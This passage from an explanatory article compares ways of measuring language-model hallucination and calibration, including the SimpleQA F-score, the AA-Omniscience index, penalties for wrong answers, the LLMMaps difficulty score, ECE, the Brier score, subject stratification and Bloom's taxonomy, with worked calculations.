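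To rank models by one number, Wei and colleagues combine two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, a paper on reducing hallucinations, uses a similar score, and *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) writes it out as

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a),

where c, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. A model that attempts everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. One that is right on 80% of its attempts can match it with only 19% of all questions right.

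The F-score gives some credit for abstaining instead of answering wrongly, but guessing can still raise it, a flaw that Wei and colleagues acknowledge and credit Kalai with pointing out. Replacing an abstention with an answer always adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and adds 2 to the top if the answer is right. On average, then, guessing raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so the threshold is lower for models with lower scores. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku, at 8.2%, a 5% chance would have been enough.

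Wei and colleagues suggest closing the loophole with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. The last column below applies a penalty of 1 to their published shares.

| Model | Right | Wrong | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

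GPT-4o drops from second place to last of the four models, behind one that answered only about one question in twenty correctly. Wei and colleagues also mention a penalty of 9. None of their eight models would have scored above zero with that penalty, because none was right on 90% of the questions it attempted.

### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues built the penalty into the main score of a benchmark, AA-Omniscience. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions, on 42 topics, from authoritative sources. The system discarded easy questions and revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

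Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The instructions ask for just the answer, and tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with each grade, the main score, called the Omniscience Index, is

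100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so the penalty k is 1 and answering improves the expected score when confidence is above 50%. A partly correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention. Accuracy and the Omniscience hallucination rate are reported separately. The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), where i, p and a are the numbers of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

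At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues' headline figures give accuracy and hallucination rate for some models, and accuracy and index for others, but the missing figure can be calculated from the other two. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39%, so it failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, and 81% of 61% is about 49%, so its index was about 39 − 49, or −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, so it got about 31% of the questions wrong. That is 49% of the 64% it did not get right, which makes its hallucination rate about 49%. Jackson and colleagues give 48% in their launch announcement, and rounding can explain the difference.

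The published figures in the table are the accuracy figures, the hallucination rates of GPT-5 and Haiku, and Opus's index. The rest are calculated from those, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong / all questions | Index | Answered-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 | 46% |
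| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models and the highest answered-error rate. It rarely answered a question it could not get right, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Its answered-error rate is two points higher than GPT-5's, a gap too small to rely on because rounding or a few partly correct answers could reverse it. Its twelve-point gap with Opus is more substantial.

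*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which calls the share of all questions answered wrongly the hallucination rate, gives an identity that explains the pattern:

wrong / all questions = share of questions answered × answered-error rate.

Haiku answered about 38% of the questions and got 58% of those wrong, so it gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions. GPT-5 answered about 88% and got 56% of those wrong, or 49% of all questions. The two models had similar error rates when they answered, but Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions as GPT-5.

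Grok 4 is easier to compare with GPT-5 because both had an accuracy of 39%. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, so it got about 39% of the questions wrong and had an index of about zero. The ten-point gap between the two models' indexes comes entirely from how they handled questions they could not answer correctly.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well models name an academic paper's authors, tried three definitions of the hallucination rate on 9,108 papers, and all three ranked the papers almost identically. The definitions combine invented and omitted names differently, but each gives the maximum error to a reply that names none of the real authors. None of them rewards an abstention, and the relative ranking of Haiku and Opus depends on whether a formula does.

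### Nearly perfect models and silent ones

The Omniscience hallucination rate gives its strangest results at the extremes. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and answers the other one wrong has a rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer. Its index is 98. A model that gets 1 right and abstains on the other 99 has a rate of 0% and an index of 1.

Something close to the second case has appeared on the leaderboard. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model than a large one to recognise its limits. For example, a model that can't process Māori can decline any question in that language, while a model with some ability in Māori has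 to assess whether it can answer. A rate of 1% may reflect an ability to recognise such limits, or it may result from refusing almost every question. Users need to see the model's accuracy alongside its hallucination rate to distinguish between these explanations.

A high hallucination rate should also be read alongside accuracy. Soon after the launch, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place on the index with 13 points, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. It guessed even more often than GPT-5 when it didn't know the answer, but it led because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of any earlier model.

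The rate still suits some tests. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests how well health assistants remember earlier conversations, uses almost the same formula because a good assistant should refuse when the answer cannot be determined. It detects refusals by searching for common phrases, so it could count an unusually worded refusal as a hallucination.

The index has a different weakness. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 at launch, ahead of GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that no model behaved that way. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

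That answers the practical worry for the models they tested, but a developer could still get a respectable score by training a model to abstain on nearly everything. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a later version might deduct half a point for each wrong answer. A model with half its answers right and half wrong would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that always abstained would still score 0. GPT-5 would have scored about 14 at launch and Haiku about 5, so both would have beaten a model that always abstained. But guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 33%.

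GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions on *KGHaluBench*. The paper favours "constructive abstention", in which the reply tells users where they can find reliable information. Neither the index nor the hallucination rate distinguishes such a reply from a bare refusal, whatever the size of the penalty for wrong answers.

### Who sets the penalty

The size of the penalty can change which model scores highest. The table below shows scores calculated from the AA-Omniscience launch figures under four different penalties.

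| Model | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 comes first when errors carry no penalty, and Opus comes first when the penalty is half a point or one point. At 3 points Haiku overtakes Opus, but a user for whom errors are that harmful would do better using none of the three. These figures come from applying the penalties to replies the models had already given. A model told in advance about a 3-point penalty might have abstained more.

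Wei and colleagues concede that any penalty is somewhat arbitrary and leave the choice to whoever has a particular use in mind. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at 1, which makes their index easy to interpret, since it is positive exactly when a model gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. But models are not told about the penalty, only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A cautious model might therefore answer only when it is 90% sure. It would abstain on questions where it was 70% sure, even though answering them would gain 0.4 points each on average, and would score lower than a model that guessed the intended threshold of 50%.

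Kalai and colleagues would remove that ambiguity by stating the threshold. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but this harm depends on the question, the application and the users, so no benchmark could set the right penalty for all of them. They think an arbitrary or even random threshold is acceptable as long as the model is given it, because developers can then agree that the marking is fair even if they would have chosen a different one.

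Epoch AI, a research organisation, explicitly applies the opposite rule. When it runs the SimpleQA Verified questions of Haas and colleagues, it tells models that this is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and asks for their single best guess. Kalai and colleagues would call this an explicit threshold of zero. It suits a test of how much a model knows, because a cautious model no longer loses marks for answers it held back. It reveals little about whether the model would have warned a user that it was guessing, so scores from Epoch AI's test and AA-Omniscience measure different things, even for the same model.

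Researchers also disagree about which tests need a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets in mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs by running tests on them. Jackson and colleagues distinguish facts, which a model should never make up, from tasks such as coding a new feature, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. Their distinction is reasonable when a failed attempt is easy to detect, such as when a test suite immediately rejects the code. It is weaker when the mistake is hard to notice, because a programmer would then want the model to warn that it is unsure, as Kalai and colleagues intend.

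Some researchers accept the case against plain accuracy but avoid setting a penalty. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) treats each decision to answer as a prediction that the model knows the answer, and combines the precision and recall of those predictions in an F1 score. This avoids having to choose k, but any formula that combines errors and abstentions in one number still weighs them against each other, as SimpleQA's F-score does implicitly. If a benchmark publishes the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, users can each apply their own penalty.

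Even a user who has decided how much to penalise wrong answers has to apply the same penalty to every error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out how serious an error is and how much doubt the model expressed. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer whether it is about a drug or an old version of a programming library.

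## Comparing a model's accuracy with its own rating of difficulty

A penalty for wrong answers works as intended only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. One early proposal tests this ability by having the model rate each question's difficulty. A wrong answer is more worrying when the model rated the question easy than when it rated it hard, because an easy rating would not have warned the user.

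*LLMMaps* (Puchert, Poonam and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a hallucination score. LLMMaps is a program that charts a model's results by subject and type of question, with the score as an optional extra. The score is based on the expectation that a model will express uncertainty when it recognises that a question is difficult. Errors on questions the model rated easy are therefore treated as strong signs of hallucination, which the paper describes as a confident response that nothing in the training data supports.

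### How the score works

The model rates each question from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest) and answers it in a separate session. The tester then works out the model's accuracy at each of the five levels. If the model is a good judge of difficulty, its accuracy should fall at every step from one level to the next. The raw score is

s = the mean of sign(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) over the steps between levels,

where xᵢ is the accuracy at level i, and the sign is +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall and 0 for no change. This runs from −1, when accuracy always falls, to 1, when it always rises. Puchert and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 ("no hallucination") to 1 ("maximal hallucination"), which means adding 1 and dividing by 2.

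Their printed formula mistakenly adds up N terms, where N is the number of levels, before dividing by N − 1. Five levels have only four steps between them, so the sum should have four terms. Dividing a sum of five terms by four could also give −1.25, which is outside the range they state.

The formula comes from engineering. In *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data*, Coble and Hines (2009) looked for measurements, such as vibration, that could help predict when a machine would fail. They wanted measurements that move in one direction as the machine wears out, since most machinery does not repair itself. Their measure subtracts the share of steps that fall from the share that rise, and correctly divides by one fewer than the number of observations. They also advise smoothing real data first, because noise can make a falling measurement appear to rise. The LLMMaps formula uses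 unsmoothed averages.

Suppose a model has these accuracies:

| Level | Accuracy | Change from the level before | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0.80 | | |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.03 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −1 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1 |

Three falls and one rise add up to −2. Dividing by four steps gives −0.5, and rescaling gives 0.25.

Puchert and colleagues also report a score of 0.25 for ChatGPT on PubMedQA, a set of 997 biomedical research questions. They use the same symbol for the raw and rescaled scores, so it is unclear which one 0.25 is. If it is the rescaled score, ChatGPT's accuracy mostly fell as the questions got harder, as in the example. If it is the raw score, accuracy rose more often than it fell, and the rescaled score would be 0.625.

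Some evidence supports each reading. Puchert and colleagues write that they calculated the figure with the formula, which gives the raw score, and they take it as a sign of a "strong misconception" by ChatGPT about its abilities. That description fits the raw score better. But a raw score of 0.25 over four steps means that accuracy rose one more time than it fell, which is possible only if it stayed exactly the same in at least one step. That would be unusual with hundreds of questions.

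### What the score leaves out

The formula gives strange results for some simple patterns:

| Accuracy from the easiest level to the hardest | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

A model that is always right and one that is always wrong get the same score. The third model gets half of its "easy" questions wrong, which is the kind of error the score is meant to detect, but still counts as free of hallucination. The fourth gets at most 5% of the questions wrong at each difficulty level but has the worst possible score.

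This happens because only the direction of each step counts. A rise of one percentage point cancels out a fall of thirty. The number of questions at each level doesn't matter either. At a level with ten questions, one answer changes the accuracy by ten points, which can easily turn a fall into a rise and add 0.25 to the rescaled score. The formula is also based on accuracy, so a model that abstains on an easy question scores the same as one that makes up an answer.

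The formula's problems are worse for small groups of questions. Puchert and colleagues found the clearest mismatch in a subfield on medical ethics and responsible research, where ChatGPT rated every question as very easy and got all of them wrong. The formula cannot score this subfield separately, because all its questions have the same difficulty rating and there are no steps between levels to count. ChatGPT also rated the questions on innate immunity as difficult and got all of them right. Both mismatches are easier to understand from the ratings and accuracies than from a score.

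Puchert and colleagues describe the score as a tool for showing what their charts can do, not a finished evaluation metric, and invite other researchers to replace it. It is fairer to judge the score as a demonstration of an idea, although the idea also depends on whether models can rate difficulty well.

More recent data suggest that models' difficulty ratings predict their accuracy only roughly. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In separate sessions, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Akimitsu also tested versions of the problems with an added passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table groups the results by how difficult the models had rated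 the original version.

| Rating of the original problem | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but were no more accurate on the ones they rated easiest than on the next group. Across the four groups, accuracy rises once and falls twice, which gives a score of 0.33 under the LLMMaps formula after rescaling. If the tiny rise between the first two groups had been an equally tiny fall, the score would have been 0.

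The score is also 0.33 for the versions with the irrelevant passage, even though the error rate on the problems rated easiest rose from 33% to 51%. These figures combine 38 models, so a single model's pattern could differ. But they show that the score can stay the same when errors on questions rated easy increase sharply.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

A difficulty rating is hard to check because a rating such as 4 out of 5 doesn't specify how likely the model is to answer correctly. Standard measures of calibration avoid this problem by having the model state its confidence as a percentage, as Wei and colleagues did with SimpleQA.

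*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, names expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common measure in research on deep learning. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin, the tester takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

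ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = mean of (p − y)².

Both measures range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. Three of the first five answers are right, and two of the second five. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.25. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 3.05, and dividing by ten gives 0.305.

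The table compares this model with two others that also get five of the ten questions right. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (3 right), 60% on five (2 right) | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
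| 50% on all ten (5 right) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (4 right), 20% on five (1 right) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn about this case. The Brier score does distinguish the second model from the third, because it also improves when a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

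ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model gets nine of ten answers right at 60% confidence and six of ten right at 90% confidence. If both groups fall into one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75% and the ECE is 0. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.3.

The Brier score has the further advantage that a model can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If an answer's real chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected score is

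q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is smallest when p equals q. The second term does not depend on the model's stated confidence, which makes Brier scores harder to compare across tests. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second model has more knowledge or was given easier questions.

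ECE and the Brier score also handle the extreme cases better than the LLMMaps score. A model that is always right and always 100% sure scores 0 on both, and one that is always wrong and always 100% sure scores 1 on both.

AUROC is the closest standard equivalent to the LLMMaps score, since it also depends only on order and works with difficulty ratings. However, AUROC takes every answer into account. The model whose accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.10 has a perfect LLMMaps score, but its AUROC would be only 0.69 if each level had the same number of questions.

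### How well stated confidence predicts errors

Current models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a specific word in a well-known book, or for information a model could not have, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, a model that guesses at random and gives a probability of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

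Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than blind guessing at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so this does not prove that larger models judge their own answers better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score matches Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated.

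A chart-reading quiz gives a clearer example. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports both accuracy and average stated confidence for it:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed equal confidence, but Gemini was wrong about five times as often. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but less confident than its accuracy warranted. Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, based the quiz on only 34 questions and asked them in several variants.

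GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on an easy quiz but not on hard mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the model's Ultra version to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state its chance for each. They excluded 13, most of which were already solved or badly posed. The model then tried the other 87. The table's counts of solved problems are calculated from the published percentages.

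| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved 9. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have given. The estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

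The LLMMaps formula would miss nearly all of this overconfidence. If a lower stated chance of success counts as greater difficulty, accuracy rises once and falls three times across the five groups, which gives a rescaled score of 0.25. The rise comes from the single problem in the top group. Without that problem, the score is 0, or "no hallucination", even though the model expected six times as many successes as it had.

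This experiment tests how well a model predicts what it can do more than how often it makes things up, because in most of the failures it left the problem unsolved rather than giving a false proof. The model also chose the problems, and some of the solutions relied on the same argument, so the nine successes are not fully independent.

A model's confidence can even fail to rank its answers correctly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on inferring an author's age from a text. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, higher confidence went with a lower chance of being right. The models that made the worst errors reported confidence between 73% and 88%. A company that sent only low-confidence answers to human reviewers would have checked the wrong ones. The task is narrow, but the result shows that a model's confidence can be informative in one area and misleading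 in another.

As ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, a stated percentage may also partly reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the model's actual uncertainty. Some hallucination detectors therefore estimate uncertainty in other ways, such as by comparing several answers to the same question.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a model will abstain when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment on three benchmarks in which the penalty for wrong answers increased. The models' stated confidence and its calibration hardly changed, as they should, because a penalty does not alter how likely an answer is to be right. But the models failed to use that confidence to decide when to abstain. If a model correctly says it is 60% sure but answers when the penalty makes abstaining the better choice, neither ECE nor the Brier score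 reflects that mistake.

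## Splitting scores by subject and cognitive level

Stratified results show which subjects or cognitive levels a model tends to get wrong. This can help users decide which answers to check when they can't rely on the model's stated confidence.

Hallucination rates vary widely by subject. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 replies from real conversations. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and 60% for questions about dates, nearly twice the overall rate.

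Scores also differ widely within a single field. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test of made-up code, with 270 prompts in 24 subcategories. When a prompt involved a nonexistent package from npm, a collection of JavaScript software, the 17 models went along with it 94% of the time. For nonexistent Java interfaces, the rate was 33% overall and 15% for the largest models. A single hallucination rate for coding would be of little use to a programmer who works only in Java.

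Overall scores can also hide differences between subjects when models are compared with people. In *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models 8,453 exercises from online courses and compared their scores with students' scores. GPT-4 scored 66% overall and the students scored 75%, but GPT-4 trailed by 1 point in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and by 19 points in social science.

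### How LLMMaps builds a subject tree

Stratifying by subject requires subject labels. Many question sets have none, and others have labels that are too broad or too detailed to be useful. LLMMaps uses ChatGPT to create them:

1. ChatGPT lists the 5 to 10 main topics of the field that the questions cover.
2. It writes a textbook outline for each topic, and the chapters become subfields. The program drops introductions and conclusions, and divides the subfields again until the tree has about three levels.
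3. ChatGPT places each question in the subfield that fits it best.
4. A model also assigns each question a cognitive level.
5. The models under test answer the questions, and the program charts their accuracy in every branch of the tree.

On the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 78% across the broadest fields. Puchert and colleagues single out genetics, regenerative medicine and infectious diseases as needing improvement. On SciQ, a set of natural science questions, ChatGPT had the highest overall accuracy, but the older GPT-3 beat it in physics. GPT-3 matched or beat ChatGPT in all but one physics subfield, so its lead does not come from a single unusual group of questions.

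A chart for several older models shows another pattern that an average would hide. On WikiFact, a set of questions about encyclopedic facts, all the models did much worse on facts about particular people, such as where someone was born or what office they held.

Puchert and colleagues showed the PubMedQA chart to three medical researchers, each with at least 11 years of experience. All three could read it after less than a minute's introduction, and they looked up their own specialties. They noticed that orthopaedics, dermatology, ophthalmology and internal medicine were missing or had too little coverage, and suggested basing the tree on the departments of a university hospital. When Puchert and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a list of such departments, the list included the missing fields.

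The subject tree therefore depends on the prompt, and so do the scores. Moving a group of questions from one branch to another can change the accuracy of both branches, even though the model's answers stay the same. The tree can also include subfields with no questions in the set. For PubMedQA, 51% of the subfields were empty, and the chart omits them by default.

Four academic researchers who worked with language models also gave interviews. All found the chart more informative than a single accuracy figure, and three said that seeing the number of questions helped them judge how far to trust a result. The interviews are evidence that people can read the chart and like it, but not that it led anyone to choose a better model.

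### What a perfect score on eight questions proves

Some models got every question right in certain subfields of SciQ. Puchert and colleagues advise caution because some of these subfields, including astronomy, contain very few questions.

A confidence interval shows how much caution is needed. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for percentages, and gives a range of true accuracies that are reasonably consistent with the result. If a model gets x of n questions right, and p = x / n, the limits of the interval are

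[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to

n / (n + z²).

If a model answers all eight questions in a group correctly, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 8 / (8 + 3.84), or 68%. A model that gets nearly a third of such questions wrong in the long run could plausibly get all eight right.

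| Questions, all answered correctly | Lower limit of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 68% |
| 14 | 78% |
| 30 | 89% |
| 100 | 96% |

The public part of AA-Omniscience has about 14 questions per topic, so even a perfect score on a topic would have a lower confidence limit of only 78%. Zhang and colleagues divided their exercises into 20 groups, and some of the groups in which a model scored 0% or 100% contained only one exercise.

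Chance can also exaggerate the gap between a model's best and worst subjects. Suppose PubMedQA's 997 questions fell evenly into eight fields, and ChatGPT's true accuracy was 70% in all of them. The highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 12 points on average. The published gap is 19 points, so accuracy probably does differ between fields, but some of the gap may be due to chance.

Testing more models does not make up for a shortage of questions. The 94% figure for nonexistent npm packages comes from 17 models but only twelve prompts, ten of which misled at least 16 of the models. *Refusing the Impossible* attributes 34% of the variation in its results to the choice of prompt. Another twelve prompts about npm packages might give quite a different rate.

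### A better model with a worse average

Stratifying can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each receive 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Model A answers all of them, while Model B abstains on 80 of the hard ones. The table shows each model's error rates on the questions it answered.

| Questions | Model A, wrong answers | Model B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 100 (5%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
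| Hard | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |

Model A has the lower error rate on both easy and hard questions but the higher error rate overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because half of the questions A answered were hard, compared with only a sixth of B's. If easy and hard questions had equal weight, B's error rate would be 29%, the average of 8% and 50%, while A's would stay at 22.5%.

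On these figures, someone who needs an answer to a particular hard question should prefer A. Someone who wants few false answers might prefer B, which gave 18 wrong answers compared with A's 45, but B also gave fewer right answers, 102 compared with 155. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses k points, A scores 155 − 45k and B scores 102 − 18k, so B scores higher when k is more than about 2.

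Even the claim that A is better on hard questions is uncertain, because B answered so few of them. The Wilson interval for B's error rate on hard questions runs from 30% to 70%, which includes A's 40%.

This kind of reversal can't occur if both models get the same questions and testers divide by all the questions asked, because each group then has the same weight for both models. It can occur with answered-error rates, or when testers score each model on its own users' conversations, since one model's users may ask harder questions.

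### Bloom's taxonomy

The usual scheme for cognitive levels was published in 1956 by Benjamin Bloom, an American educational psychologist, and his colleagues to help teachers plan courses and assess students. The revised version has six levels. The example questions below all concern one fact, that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude.

| Level | What the learner does | Example question |
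|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls a fact | Does water boil at a higher or lower temperature on a mountain? |
| Understand | Explains an idea | Why does altitude change the boiling point? |
| Apply | Uses knowledge in a new situation | How should a cook adjust the boiling time for potatoes in a mountain hut? |
| Analyse | Breaks something into parts and relates them | Potatoes took longer to cook in the hut than at home, where the pan and stove were different. What would show whether altitude was the cause? |
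| Evaluate | Judges something by a standard | A guidebook advises mountain cooks to turn up the heat under boiling water. Is this good advice? |
| Create | Produces something new | Design a lesson that teaches children about altitude and boiling. |

A model might answer the first question from memory and still accept the guidebook's bad advice. (Once water is boiling, more heat makes it boil away faster without making it hotter.) Testing several levels could therefore show whether a model can use a fact as well as repeat it.

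*StructEval* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) automated this idea. The program starts with an existing question, such as one about varieties of apple, and identifies the topic it tests. It then retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has GPT-3.5 write candidate questions at each of the six levels. It removes questions that can't be answered from the passages and those that every model in a test group gets right. It also adds questions about related concepts. The program turned 13,100 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, into 168,900.

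The new questions were meant to give reliable scores even if a model had already seen the original test. To check this, the researchers trained five models on data that included the original questions and answers. LLaMA-2-13B scored 32 points higher on the original questions than a version trained without them, but less than 1 point higher on the new ones. Rewording the original questions gave much less protection against inflated scores.

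The new questions also produced more stable rankings. Cao and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 subjects at random from MMLU and ranked 13 models on them. The most common ranking of all 13 models appeared in 1.24% of the draws with the original questions and in 33.17% with the new ones.

Neither experiment shows that the cognitive levels themselves made the difference. Memorised answers would help little on any questions with new content, whatever their cognitive level. The new set was also about 13 times as large as the original, which alone would make rankings steadier.

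### Accuracy by cognitive level

Zhang and colleagues found that both the models and the students did worst at the middle levels, so accuracy did not fall steadily as the level rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applying knowledge often involves calculations or deductions that models easily get wrong, while their skill with language helps them to analyse and evaluate. Accuracy also depended on other features of the questions, such as the position of the correct option. GPT-4 answered 73% of single-choice questions correctly when that option came first and 52% when it came last.

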